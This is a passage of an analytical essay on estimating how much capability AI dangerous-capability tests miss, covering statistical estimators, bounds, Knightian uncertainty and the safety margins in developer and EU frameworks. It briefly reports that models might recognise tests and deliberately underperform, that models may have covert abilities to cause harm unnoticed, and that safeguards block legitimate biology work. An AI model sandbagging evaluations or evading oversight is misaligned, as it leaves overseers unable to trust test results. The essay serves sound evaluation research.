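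Anne Chao's estimator goes further and gives the number of missing species. Schmitz and Rahmann (2025), in *A comprehensive review and evaluation of species richness estimation*, show one way to derive it. If every species turns up $\lambda$ times on average, and purely by chance, the number seen once divided by the number never seen is about $\lambda$. The number seen twice divided by the number seen once is about $\lambda/2$. The first ratio is therefore twice the second, which gives

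$$f_0 \approx \frac{f_1^2}{2f_2},$$

where $f_0$ is the number of species never seen and $f_2$ the number seen exactly twice. When some species are much rarer than others, the formula tends to give too low a number, especially if the sample is a small part of the population. Ecologists therefore treat it as a lower bound.

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies these estimators to fuzzing, in which a fuzzer feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs to find faults. Each route an input takes through the program's code counts as a species. After 12 hours of testing one image-processing program, the fuzzer had tried 63.6 million inputs, and 447 routes had appeared only once, so the estimated chance that the next input would take a new route was about 7 in a million. After a week the fuzzer had found 5,392 routes, and Chao's estimator gave a total of 5,408.

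This looks very close to what a safety tester needs. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains that if fuzzing has found no errors, the Good–Turing figure is an upper bound on the probability that the next input will expose one. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) applies a version of the estimator to language models. It uses the number of facts that appear only once or twice in a model's answers to estimate how many more the model encodes but hasn't yet produced.

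We can apply the same idea to elicitation methods by treating each task as a species and each method as a trap that catches some of them. This is an illustration, not an established way to measure the elicitation gap. Suppose testers try ten methods on 100 tasks. Together the methods solve 60 tasks, of which 8 are solved by exactly one method and 4 by exactly two. For data of this kind, Khalighifar, Jiménez and colleagues (2020), in *Inventory statistics meet big data*, give a version of Chao's formula with a small correction for the number of traps. With $n = 10$ methods, $Q_1 = 8$ and $Q_2 = 4$, the number of further tasks that such methods could solve is

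$$\frac{n-1}{n} \times \frac{Q_1^2}{2Q_2} = \frac{9}{10} \times \frac{64}{8} = 7.2.$$

So the estimated total is about 67 tasks instead of 60. A companion formula in Böhme's paper estimates how quickly the missing tasks would turn up. An eleventh method should add about 0.7 tasks, and ten more methods about 4.7.

The result depends heavily on a few tasks. If exactly two methods had solved two tasks rather than four, the estimate would double to 14.4. If two of the eight tasks solved by only one method were solved by cheating or lucky guesses, it would fall to about 4. Khalighifar and colleagues found a similar weakness in a simulation with 100 real species. The estimate levelled off at 100, but rose above it once the sample was large enough to include a few very rare recording errors.

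A bigger problem is the assumption that new methods will resemble the old ones. Suppose all ten methods are prompts for a model without tools, and 25 of the 40 unsolved tasks require running a program. The estimate is still 7, but the model might solve all 25 if given a scaffold that can run programs. The counts of 8 and 4 don't include those tasks, because no prompt could have solved any of them.

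The estimated number of missing tasks can fall as testing gets worse. If the ten prompts are nearly identical, they may all solve the same 60 tasks. Then no task is solved by only one or two methods, and the estimate is zero. Ten very different methods would be a much more thorough search, but the estimate would probably be higher because more tasks would be solved by only one method.

Böhme says the estimates hold only for inputs the fuzzer can generate. Even among those, the forecasts can fail if the fuzzer keeps inputs that reach new code and builds on them, because one discovery can then lead to many others. Ten minutes into one test of such a fuzzer, it had covered 70.5 per cent of the program's statements. The forecast for five minutes later was 71.7 per cent, but the actual figure was 83.3 per cent. Most of Böhme's other forecasts for that program were within a percentage point, but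 they drew on huge numbers of inputs, while a tester may have only ten methods.

Engineers also build on successful methods and choose what to try next, instead of drawing methods at random. The estimator assumes a fixed population of methods, but the set of possible methods grows over time. The estimator could still provide an easy warning sign. If many tasks are each solved by only one method, the testers should keep looking. If few are, they have probably found most of the gains available from that kind of method.

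### Whether the gap has a limit

Statistics can't settle how much an entirely new kind of method would add, but there is good reason to expect a limit. Weak models stay weak, as Lifland and colleagues' comparison of GPT-2 with GPT-4 suggests. A model has only so much knowledge and skill to draw out, and a method that supplied what the model lacks, for example by putting the full solution in the prompt, would no longer be elicitation.

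Another reason is that improvements seem to be getting harder to find. On SWE-bench Verified, for example, Claude Opus 4.5 depended much less on its scaffold than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. Developers now use reinforcement learning to train models to do much of what users once had to get through prompting, which may leave less for anyone else to gain.

Many developers have also kept fine-tuning old public base models, but the new versions mostly stayed below Zhang and colleagues' earlier boundaries. If large gains were easy to find, one of them would probably have found them.

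The last two arguments are strongest for tasks and methods that people have already explored, which are mostly not the dangerous ones. Diminishing returns within one family of methods also don't rule out large gains from another. By 2024, people had spent years improving prompts and scaffolds, yet reasoning training produced the large jump from GPT-4o to o1.

One argument for an open-ended gap is that new models make new methods possible. Very large token budgets, for example, became useful only with newer models. Older models' small gains are therefore a poor guide to what newer models might gain, although the new methods don't widen the gap for the older models.

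AI can also take over the search, as an agent did when it improved GPT-5.4's scaffold for Lin and colleagues. The same approach could work on an old model whose weights are public, with a much stronger model doing the engineering. Human teams' failure to find a better method by 2024 is therefore weaker evidence than it was, because a search that once took months of skilled labour may soon take very little. A faster search would bring attackers closer to the limit of what the model can do, but it can't draw out an ability the model lacks.

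There is very probably a limit to what any fixed model can be made to do, but it is hard to find. For an old, weak model, testers can get a rough idea of the limit by giving a much stronger model the best methods available. If the stronger model still can't do a dangerous task, the weaker one probably can't be made to do it either. The stronger model needs those methods because enhancements have often let a small model beat a much larger one that went without them, as the verifier did for GPT-3. Even then, a new method could overturn the result by making both models succeed. Testers also can't use this approach on the most capable model of the day, which is usually the one that worries people most, because there is no stronger model to compare it with.

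## Whether the estimates turn Knightian uncertainty into risk

An analyst can estimate a 10 per cent chance that a model will pass a danger threshold, even without being able to test what future methods will achieve. An insurer might give the same figure for a warehouse fire. The trust each figure deserves depends on how the analyst or insurer arrived at it.

### Knight's three kinds of probability

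The economist Frank Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, distinguished three kinds of probability. A priori probabilities come from calculation alone, like the chance of rolling a six with a perfect die. Statistical probabilities come from counting cases. Insurers can't calculate from first principles how many buildings will burn down, but they can estimate it from records of past fires. Similarly, a champagne producer can't tell which bottles will burst, but knows roughly what share will, and treats the loss as an ordinary cost.

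Knight called the third kind "estimates". A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory has too few similar cases to calculate a frequency. They judge how the investment will turn out, may also judge how reliable that judgement is, and can express its reliability as a fraction. Knight thought this fraction had only the form of a probability, and that treating it as an objective one was "fatally misleading".

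Knight used "risk" for the measurable kinds of probability and "uncertainty" for the third kind, estimates, but the boundary is gradual. He accepted that people can turn estimates into statistical probabilities by tabulating how similar judgements turned out, and that almost every situation resembles some others.

A priori probabilities are rare in elicitation, apart from the chance of guessing a multiple-choice answer correctly. The success rate of a known scaffold at a tested budget is a statistical probability. If testers extrapolate its effort curve to a larger budget, the result is at first an estimate. It becomes a statistical probability once they have checked enough similar extrapolations against held-out results. $G_{\text{effort}}$, the part of the gap that comes from giving the tested methods more resources, is therefore mostly measurable.

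$G_{\text{untried}}$, the part of the gap due to existing methods that testers didn't use, is harder to classify as risk or uncertainty. Testers could count how often a published scaffold has beaten an in-house one, but researchers publish successes more readily than failures. A scaffold that helps one model may also do nothing for another, so the count would combine cases that are only loosely alike.

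$G_{\text{future}}$, the part due to later inventions, is closest to the manufacturer's problem. An analyst could tabulate how much past models' scores rose in the two years after release. But people usually stop working on a model once a better one appears, and techniques as different as calculators and reasoning training are hardly a group of similar cases. Knight also mentioned events so revolutionary and unexpected that failing to foresee them hardly counts as an error of judgement. An analyst can't use a record of ordinary improvements to estimate how often such events happen.

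### Probabilities from bets

Frank Ramsey, Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage gave a different answer, known as subjectivism. They took a probability to be a person's degree of belief, as shown by the bets the person would accept. Suppose a ticket pays $100 if anyone gets a certain model to score 65 per cent on a certain test within a year. Someone who values the ticket at $30 gives the event a probability of 30 per cent. Savage proved that anyone whose choices obey certain rules of consistency acts as if they had assigned a probability to every event, even events with no past cases to count.

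Ellsberg (1961) acknowledged in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* that, on this view, much, and perhaps all, of what Knight called unmeasurable can be measured. That is a good reply to anyone who says that a probability for $G_{\text{future}}$ is impossible. But the bet measures the bettor's belief, not the model's ability. Another person might value the same ticket at $3 and be just as consistent, and the rules give no way to tell which of them is better informed.

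Ellsberg also doubted that people's choices always reveal a probability. One of his examples has two urns of 100 balls each. One contains 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other contains red and black balls in an unknown proportion. Most people don't mind which colour they bet on in either urn, but for either colour, they would rather draw from the urn with the known proportion.

No single set of probabilities can explain this. Preferring the known urn for a bet on red implies that the chance of red in the unknown urn is below 50 per cent, and preferring the known urn for a bet on black implies the same about black, but the two chances must add up to 100 per cent. Ellsberg tried such bets on other theorists, including Savage, who made choices that broke his own rules and stood by them on reflection.

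Testers may face the same kind of choice. Suppose one scaffold has completed a dangerous task in 500 of 1,000 runs, and the best guess for an untried scaffold is also 50 per cent. Reporting only the 50 per cent figure would make the two look equally well understood. Ellsberg found that many people in such situations act as if bad outcomes were somewhat more likely than their best estimates imply. A cautious developer who did this would treat the untried scaffold as more dangerous.

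Using a set of probabilities instead of one can keep the difference visible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set to a committee in which each member holds a precise opinion. If three members put the chance of a model passing the threshold at 5, 20 and 50 per cent, the committee's range is 5 to 50 per cent. Each member revises their own figure when new evidence arrives. For the scaffold with 1,000 runs, all the members' figures would be close to 50 per cent.

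But the range depends on who is on the committee. If it includes every consistent opinion, the range for an untried method is 0 to 100 per cent. Some theorists also reject the usual lesson from Ellsberg's bets. Al-Najjar and Weinstein, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, think people avoid the unknown urn because they suspect that whoever offers the bet has rigged it. A similar suspicion would be reasonable in elicitation, because attackers choose whichever method works best for them.

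### Bounds without assumptions

In *Policy Analysis with Incredible Certitude*, the economist Charles Manski (2011) criticised analysts who make exact predictions that their evidence can't support. With the same data, stronger assumptions lead to stronger but less credible conclusions, which Manski calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility.

Manski's main example is a forecast from March 2010, when the Congressional Budget Office told Congress that a health care reform would cut federal deficits by $138 billion over ten years. The office gave no margin of error. For the following decade, it offered only a broad range, saying the uncertainties were too great for detailed figures. Manski accepts that forecasts get harder with distance, but sees no reason for uncertainty to begin suddenly in year eleven.

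*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) recommends starting with what the data show under the weakest assumptions. If some outcomes in a survey are missing, the analyst calculates the result twice, using the lowest and then the highest values the missing outcomes could take. The true result must lie between these two. Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't narrow this range, because the new data will have gaps too.

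The same reasoning applies to elicitation. Let $S_0$ be the share of tasks that a model solved in testing, and $u$ the share of the unsolved tasks that some method available to the actor would solve. The attainable share is then

$$R = S_0 + (1 - S_0)\,u.$$

The test results contain no information about $u$, which could be anything from 0 to 1, so

$$S_0 \le R \le 1.$$

If a model scores 40 per cent on 100 tasks, its attainable success rate lies between 40 and 100 per cent. The model can reach a danger threshold of 65 per cent if and only if the available methods would solve at least 25 of the 60 unsolved tasks. The lower bound holds only if the measured successes are genuine and the actor is as well equipped as the testers.

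Repeating the same test only makes the estimate of 40 more precise. Other methods can raise the lower bound, perhaps to 52 and then to 60, but lowering the upper bound requires an assumption about $u$, no matter how many methods fail.

If several assumptions each imply a range and all of them hold, the true value must lie where the ranges overlap. In one of Manski's examples, data from three clinicians put patients' chance of survival at 40 to 70 per cent, 20 to 60 per cent and 50 to 100 per cent. If the chance is the same for all three clinicians' patients, it must be between 50 and 60 per cent. The narrowest range, 40 to 70 per cent, does not affect the result.

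Suppose that a stronger model scores 80 per cent with the best known methods, and that testers assume the weaker model can't beat it. They also take 54 per cent, the upper edge of what other developers have achieved with similar compute, as a limit. Combined with the weaker model's measured score of 40 per cent, this gives a range of 40 to 54 per cent, which is below the threshold of 65. The 80 per cent limit doesn't narrow the range, so the conclusion that the model is below the threshold depends entirely on the 54 per cent limit. If another team later gets 60 per cent from the same model, the assumption behind that limit must be false, but it remains unproven if nobody does.

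### The assumptions behind each estimate

The table lists the main assumptions that narrow the range of 40 to 100 per cent for three kinds of estimate: totals of compute-equivalent gains (CEGs), quantile boundaries drawn from other developers' scores, and extended effort curves.

| Estimate | Assumption | What could show it to be false |
|---|---|---|
| CEG total | Developers trained the plain models in each comparison well | Repeating the comparison with better-trained models |
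| CEG total | Gains on public benchmarks carry over to the dangerous task | Trying the enhancements on that task |
| CEG total | The guessed composability is right | Testing combinations on one fixed model |
| CEG total | Performance on the dangerous task rises with compute at a known rate | Testing plain models of several sizes, if they can attempt the task |
| CEG total | The list includes every enhancement that matters | Finding one that it leaves out |
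| CEG total, projected forward | New enhancements will arrive as fast as earlier ones did | Waiting |
| Quantile boundary | The model is no better than others with the same compute | Fine-tuning that model past the boundary |
| Quantile boundary | Developers tried as hard on the dangerous task as on public benchmarks | A well-funded attempt at the dangerous task |
| Quantile boundary | Better scaffolds and larger token budgets add nothing | Running the best fine-tuned models with both |
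| Quantile boundary | The few scores above the line are flukes or the result of tuning to the test | Retesting those models on new questions |
| Quantile boundary | The line won't move before the chosen date | Waiting |
| Extended curve | The chosen formula holds beyond the tested budgets | Runs at a larger budget |
| Extended curve | The model won't start working differently on longer runs | Runs at a larger budget |
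| Extended curve | The actor will stop at the chosen budget | Evidence of what such actors spend |
| Extended curve | No other method does better | Finding one that does |

Testers could check many of these assumptions now, and a single one can decide the outcome. Suppose the measured 40 per cent came from a plain model, and each tenfold increase in compute adds 5 points on the dangerous task. With SaferAI's formula and its CEGs up to October 2023, a composability constant of 0.3 gives an attainable score of about 55 per cent. A constant of 0.6 gives 63, just below the threshold, and 0.8 gives 72. All three constants are within the range SaferAI considered defensible. The choice of formula matters just as much for extended curves, as the three projections from AISI's two measurements showed.

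The assumption that no better method exists is different, because testers can't confirm it by failing to find one. All the data so far fit both the assumption and its opposite. Manski points out that an analyst can keep such an assumption forever by insisting that others prove it wrong. In elicitation, the person who proves it wrong may be an attacker who doesn't intend to disclose the result.

### Allowing for a flawed argument

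Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula for cases in which the argument behind a probability may itself be wrong. Let $q$ be the probability that the argument is sound, $p_{\text{sound}}$ the probability of the event if it is, and $p_{\text{flawed}}$ the probability of the event if it isn't. The overall probability $p$ is then

$$p = q\,p_{\text{sound}} + (1 - q)\,p_{\text{flawed}}.$$

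A report that puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion gives only $p_{\text{sound}}$. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of the catastrophe if it is flawed. The overall probability is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

For the elicitation gap, let the event be that an actor can get a model past the danger threshold by a given date, and count the argument as sound if the testers' list of methods is complete. Suppose the probability of danger is 2 per cent if the list is complete and 30 per cent if it isn't, and there is a 20 per cent chance that it isn't. Then

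$$p = 0.80 \times 0.02 + 0.20 \times 0.30 = 0.076.$$

Of the 7.6 per cent, 6 percentage points come from the possibility that the list is incomplete, and only 1.6 from the case the testers measured. If more testing cut the 2 per cent to 0.2, the total would fall only to 6.2 per cent. If experts who accept the same measurements put the chance of an incomplete list anywhere from 5 to 50 per cent, and the danger in that case anywhere from 10 to 60 per cent, their totals would range from 2.4 to 31 per cent.

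Ord and colleagues argue that a flaw in a very low estimate is more likely to mean that the true probability is higher than lower, because almost any alternative is higher. With a high estimate, the correction is downwards. If the testers had found a 60 per cent probability of danger, and the other two figures stayed the same, the formula would reduce it to 54 per cent.

A second argument reduces the chance of error if it is independent of the first. Suppose two teams each have a 20 per cent chance of missing an important method. If their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that both do is 4 per cent, and the total probability of danger falls from 7.6 to about 3.1 per cent. But teams that read the same papers tend to miss the same things. No team can try a method that nobody has invented, so a second team may barely change the result for $G_{\text{future}}$.

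Ord and colleagues suggest looking for errors separately in an argument's theory, its model and its calculations. SaferAI's projection could go wrong in all three places. Its theory is that training compute is a sensible scale for the value of enhancements, its model is the composability formula, and its calculations include an unexplained jump in the total for fine-tuning data. If $T$, $M$ and $C$ mean that the theory and model are adequate and the calculations correct, the probability that the whole argument is sound is

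$$q = P(T)\,P(M \mid T)\,P(C).$$

An analyst who put these at 95, 85 and 99 per cent would get an 80 per cent chance that the argument is sound.

Some of these probabilities have a statistical basis. Ord and colleagues cite a check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* which found that roughly 11 per cent of the statistical results were flawed, mostly through rounding and copying errors. Counting how often a list of elicitation methods turned out to be incomplete would be much harder, because somebody would have to keep looking for better methods on many old models. The 20 and 30 per cent in the example are therefore estimates in Knight's sense, and although the formula combines them correctly, it doesn't give them a better basis.

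### Arguments for and against giving a number

Developers have to decide whether to release a model even when they have no well-founded probability of danger. Suppose a delay would cost $50 million and prevent a possible disaster costing $1 billion. A developer who cares only about expected cost and releases the model anyway is acting as if the disaster were less than 5 per cent likely. Defenders of rough numbers would rather write that guess down, so that others can dispute it. Knight gives them some support by conceding that, in a single isolated decision, it makes no practical difference whether the uncertainty is measurable.

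Publishing numbers also makes mistakes easier to find. SaferAI's projection is weak, but because SaferAI published the gains and exponents behind it, readers can see that composability affects the result more than anything else in the calculation. A developer who said only that future improvements were "unlikely to be significant" would give critics much less to examine.

Defenders add that people can score forecasts. Scoring a single forecast shows little, because a forecaster who says 2 per cent and one who says 30 per cent both think the event is unlikely. But over 20 comparable models, the first expects 0.4 events on average and the second expects 6. Forecasters would have to specify an actor, a budget and a date, and somebody would have to keep working on each model until that date. Otherwise a model could appear safe only because people had stopped working on it.

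Critics worry that readers will mistake a figure such as 7.6 per cent for a measurement and forget where it came from. Manski tells of an economist who offered President Lyndon Johnson a range. Johnson supposedly replied that ranges are for cattle. Economic consultants have told Manski that their clients don't want ranges either. He replies that most people give sensible answers when researchers ask them for probabilities, and he sees no reason to expect less of policymakers. He objects only to single numbers presented without the assumptions behind them.

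The critics' other complaint is that no test can show an estimate of the gap to be too large. In an online debate among AI safety researchers, one gave the example of a claim that the best current models could automate 95 per cent of AI research tasks if a strong team spent four years on elicitation, using a tenth of the models' pre-training compute. He thought most people concerned about AI risk would reject this claim, but nobody has a way to prove it false. Developers replace their models within months, so nobody spends four years on one. In his view, the last models that people had explored thoroughly were the BERT language models and ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, because thousands of researchers worked on them for years.

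Another participant replied that the claim was too vague and, on some readings, might already be true. If it meant almost complete automation, they argued, extrapolating trends and putting more effort into testing would give a fairly good idea of whether it was right. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks evidence is useless here, since evidence can make a claim much less likely without ruling it out. But any extrapolation would rely on assumptions like those in the table, and even four years of failure would be evidence only against the methods the team tried.

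Someone can always argue for delaying a release by claiming that a large elicitation gap remains, or for going ahead by claiming that the gap has closed. The second claim can at least be refuted by finding one better elicitation method, but that may happen too late.

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that regulators require developers to publish and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations. Outside experts would review the result, and development would stop if the justifications were inadequate. One assumption the paper lists is that evaluators have elicited the model's full capabilities.

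Barnett and Thiergart think this assumption may be justifiable when the danger is misuse by people. Evaluators have an advantage over misusers because they can fine-tune a version of the model without safety training, while the public gets only monitored access. When the danger is that a model might act on its own, evaluators have to get close to the model's true limit, and Barnett and Thiergart see no current way for evaluators to show that they have. Evaluators can also lose their advantage over misusers once a developer publishes a model's weights, because attackers can then fine-tune it too and can wait for better methods.

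Publishing assumptions would help whether or not a developer also gives a number, and would partly answer the complaint about false precision. A developer can't publish an assumption it hasn't noticed, though outside reviewers might spot it. Barnett and Thiergart also point out that evaluators have no track record of accurate forecasts, and may have few generations of models left in which to build one before models become dangerous.

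### Where a probability is justified

Testers can justify a probability for $G_{\text{effort}}$ at the budgets they have tried. At larger budgets, they can justify one only as far as their record of similar extrapolations extends. A good record of extrapolating across twentyfold increases in tokens wouldn't support extrapolating across a thousandfold increase. Without any record, showing the results of several formulas is more honest than putting a narrow interval around one of them.

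Testers don't need a probability for most of $G_{\text{untried}}$ because they can run the methods. If a published scaffold raises the score from 52 to 60 per cent, 60 per cent is the new lower bound. For methods that are too expensive or need access the testers lack, they can use results from similar models to estimate roughly how often such methods raise the score. This estimate is more reliable if the results include methods that failed.

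The uncertainty about $G_{\text{future}}$ remains Knightian. Subjectivists are right that anyone can state a probability, and a range of expert opinions is more informative than no estimate. But these probabilities describe the experts' beliefs, and none of the methods for estimating the gap turns them into measured frequencies.

The bounds at least make the question more specific. If existing methods bring the score to 60 per cent on 100 tasks and the threshold is 65 per cent, future methods would have to solve 5 of the remaining 40 tasks. Experts can examine each of the 40 failures and judge whether the model lacked knowledge, made a planning error or just needed a tool it didn't have.

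## Using an estimate to set a safety margin

A developer can act early on an uncertain estimate by setting a trigger below the danger threshold and taking protective measures once a model's measured score reaches it. The gap between the trigger and the threshold is the safety margin, which has to cover any capability the testers failed to elicit and any that later enhancements will add.

### Calculating a trigger

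Let $D$ be the danger threshold and $G_{\text{now}}$ the part of the elicitation gap that existing methods could close, which is $G_{\text{effort}}$ plus $G_{\text{untried}}$. Let $s$ be the number of points a benchmark gains from each tenfold increase in training compute, $g$ the yearly gain from new enhancements in orders of magnitude of compute, and $h$ the number of years the decision has to hold. Then

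$$\text{trigger} = D - G_{\text{now}} - s\,g\,h.$$

For example, an invented benchmark might have a danger threshold of 60 points and a gain of 15 points per tenfold increase in compute. If we assume for now that the testers missed nothing, $G_{\text{now}}$ is zero. SaferAI's slopes ranged from 0.6 to 1.6 orders of magnitude a year. One year of enhancements would add 9 points at the lowest slope and 24 at the highest, so the trigger would be 51 or 36 points.

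| How long the decision has to hold | Trigger at 0.6 a year | Trigger at 1.6 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 57.75 | 54 |
| 6 months | 55.5 | 48 |
| 1 year | 51 | 36 |
| 2 years | 42 | 12 |
| 3 years | 33 | −12 |

A model that scores 45 would need protective measures if the one-year trigger is 36, but not if it is 51. If the testers also think existing methods would add 5 points, every trigger in the table falls by 5.

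The time period matters as much as the slope. With three months between decisions, the two slopes give triggers less than 4 points apart. Over three years, the higher slope gives a trigger below zero, so even a model that failed every task would need protection. This absurd result occurs because the formula assumes a straight line, with no diminishing returns. A developer who publishes a model's weights can't take them back, so $h$ has no limit and the formula soon stops being useful.

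An effort curve can supply part of $G_{\text{now}}$ in points, without converting from compute, but it doesn't make the margin much more certain. In the earlier example of extending a curve from 50 million to 1 billion tokens, the projected gain ranged from 5 to 45 points, depending on the formula.

### Anthropic's 2023 buffer

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) committed to testing for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. Effective compute is roughly the compute a model would have needed without improvements in training techniques, so it is close to the unit used for compute-equivalent gains (CEGs). Anthropic aimed for a sixfold safety buffer, larger than the fourfold testing interval, so that training could continue while the tests ran.

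On the invented benchmark, a factor of 6 corresponds to 11.7 points and a factor of 4 to 9 points. A model that just missed the trigger at one test could use up 9 points of the buffer before the next test. The remaining 2.6 points, a factor of 1.5, would have to cover any capability the testers had missed. New enhancements alone would use them up in about three and a half months at SaferAI's lower slope and about six weeks at the higher one.

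Anthropic put the buffer into practice by making its tests easier to pass. In the planned tests of whether a model could operate and spread on its own, a model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, and passing half the tasks triggered the response. If tries are independent, a model that succeeds only 7 per cent of the time on every task would pass about half of them on average. Anthropic chose this rule because it thought a 10 per cent success rate could probably be raised a lot without much difficulty. It gave no measurements to support this assumption about the elicitation gap, and it didn't show how a 50 per cent pass mark corresponds to a factor of 6.

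The policy also set an effort level by giving testers a budget of about $1,000 per attempt, roughly the cost of eight hours of an expert's time. Testers had to raise that budget to allow for known improvements they hadn't yet implemented. If a released model later turned out to be more capable than the tests had shown, Anthropic would stop offering it to new customers and check existing uses for serious risks.

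The factor of 6 can't have come from the CEG estimates by Davidson and colleagues, which appeared three months later. The only reason Anthropic gave for choosing 6 was that it was larger than the testing interval.

### What replaced the numbers

Anthropic dropped the factor of 6 in October 2024 because, according to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the science of evaluations was "not currently mature enough to make confident predictions about the precise buffer". In the 2024 version, Anthropic instead asked testers to match the effort expected of adversaries and to estimate informally how further scaling and research would affect the results. It also extended the maximum interval between full assessments from three months to six, because the shorter interval had led teams to favour frequent tests over thorough ones.

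The version that took effect in July 2026 has no numerical margin and mentions elicitation only in the change log. Anthropic now commits to publishing a risk report every three to six months with its evidence about capabilities and reasoning about risk. This approach is more flexible but gives outsiders less to check.

Graders estimated that reproducing the work expert teams did with Claude Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days without the model, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), a commentary on Anthropic's November models, Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the company's second threshold for biological risk, but asks how many days would have meant that it had. Without an answer, nobody outside the company can tell how much margin is left.

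Anthropic still uses a compute-equivalent measure in its threshold for automated research, which includes a doubling of the rate of AI progress. In the company's example, progress worth a factor of 9 in effective compute each year would have to reach a factor of 81. Anthropic counts expected progress as well as observed progress, which partly serves as a safety margin. Mowshowitz disputes Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 did not cross the threshold. He cites METR's estimate in early November that AI had sped up research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. The estimate concerned a different internal model, but Mowshowitz considers the two models reasonably close in capability.

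OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 has no numerical margin either. OpenAI committed to approximating what the adversary in each threat scenario could get out of a model, using the best available scaffolds and a version of the model that rarely refuses. It acknowledged that any single round of elicitation gives only a lower bound, and promised to reassess models as techniques change.

Google DeepMind came closer to giving a number in its Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024. The company aimed to test models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress, and to design warning tests that left an adequate buffer, but it didn't specify the buffer's size. In a 2025 revision, it said it would try to give models suitable scaffolding during tests.

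### The European Union's wording

The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires signatories to use at least "state-of-the-art" elicitation, which must minimise both under-elicitation and deception by the model. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists the Code's example methods, including more computation per task, better scaffolds and tools, fine-tuning and prompt engineering.

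The Code requires a safety margin that is "appropriate" for the risk. Signatories have to allow for capability improvements after the assessment, under-elicitation, and how accurate similar past assessments were. The Code contains no figure or formula for the margin. METR's (2025) outline of a compliant safety framework simply repeats the requirement for "appropriate safety margins".

That wording carries some legal weight, although signing the Code is voluntary. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that regulators will assume a company that follows the Code complies with the AI Act.

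The reference to past accuracy is the most useful part, because a developer that has checked its extrapolations against held-out results could base its margin on the typical error of those extrapolations. Neither the Code nor any of the company policies described here derives a margin from such errors, an effort curve or a CEG.

### Thresholds that include a budget

In a talk at the ICML machine learning conference, Brown argued that safety frameworks should account for high-compute use and that single scores hide trends that matter for safety. One way to act on this is to attach a compute budget to a framework's trigger for safeguards.

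Suppose the trigger is 51 points at any cost up to $1,000 per task. Model A scores 35 with $10 per task and 55 with $1,000, while Model B scores 48 and 50. A test at $10 makes B look more dangerous, but only A reaches the trigger. If the developer tests up to $1,000, it doesn't need a separate allowance for tokens within that budget, because the test measures their effect. It still needs an allowance for better elicitation methods, and somebody has to decide that $1,000 is what a relevant attacker would spend.

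The philosopher Toby Ord, a co-author of the formula for flawed arguments in the previous section, argued in a 2025 paper on inference scaling and AI governance that rapid growth in the computation used to run models would undermine rules based on training compute. If a model's abilities depend heavily on how much its users spend running it, a limit on training compute can miss a modest model that becomes dangerous when run on a large budget. This is a reason to include running costs in a threshold, but it doesn't provide a formula for the margin.

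### A finding that depends on limited capability

The size of the margin matters most when a developer's main evidence of safety is that a model can't do something. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is an example. The first claim in its section on misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its developers didn't intend) is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, such as the ability to cause harm without anyone noticing. One limitation the section lists is that these capabilities might be stronger than Anthropic believes.

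In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this case for METR. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

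A large elicitation gap would therefore undermine the main reason for the finding. Jurkovic and colleagues couldn't test for such a gap experimentally, because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic also had the right to veto the review or redact parts of it, although it made no redactions.

Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic acknowledged models might recognise tests more often than researchers realise and could deliberately underperform on them. A safety margin based on how much honest models improved with better prompts wouldn't cover this underperformance.

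METR's other reviews show that a low-risk conclusion can be right without being well supported. In May 2026, METR found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low. In November, after getting much deeper access to company data, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. These findings are compatible because the threshold is meant to be crossed while risk is still low. But the margin gives warning only if the developer notices the crossing.

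### A larger fixed margin

A regulator or developer can most simply allow for methods that nobody has invented yet by enlarging the margin. On the hypothetical benchmark, adding 10 points to the 9-point margin would lower the trigger from 51 to 41 for every model.

The public bears the harm if the margin is too small, but if it is too large, developers lose sales and users lose access to safe models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives examples of the effects of caution in a reply that Mowshowitz reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026 but didn't release them generally until June, when it had stronger safeguards against hacking. Amodei thinks the delay probably lost the company a significant part of its several-month lead. He also says that Anthropic's biology safeguards block enough legitimate work that biologists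 joke about them.

A fixed margin also rewards weak testing. Suppose two developers have equally capable models and the trigger is 41. The developer that tests thoroughly measures 46 and must add protection before release, while the one that uses a poor scaffold measures 38 and can release its model without it. A fixed margin therefore needs a minimum standard of elicitation, such as the budget in Anthropic's 2023 policy or the Code's state-of-the-art requirement.

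To choose a better figure, a regulator would need to know how much the scores of earlier models rose after their first tests. Developers hold most of that information, including the results of methods they never published.

### Findings that expire

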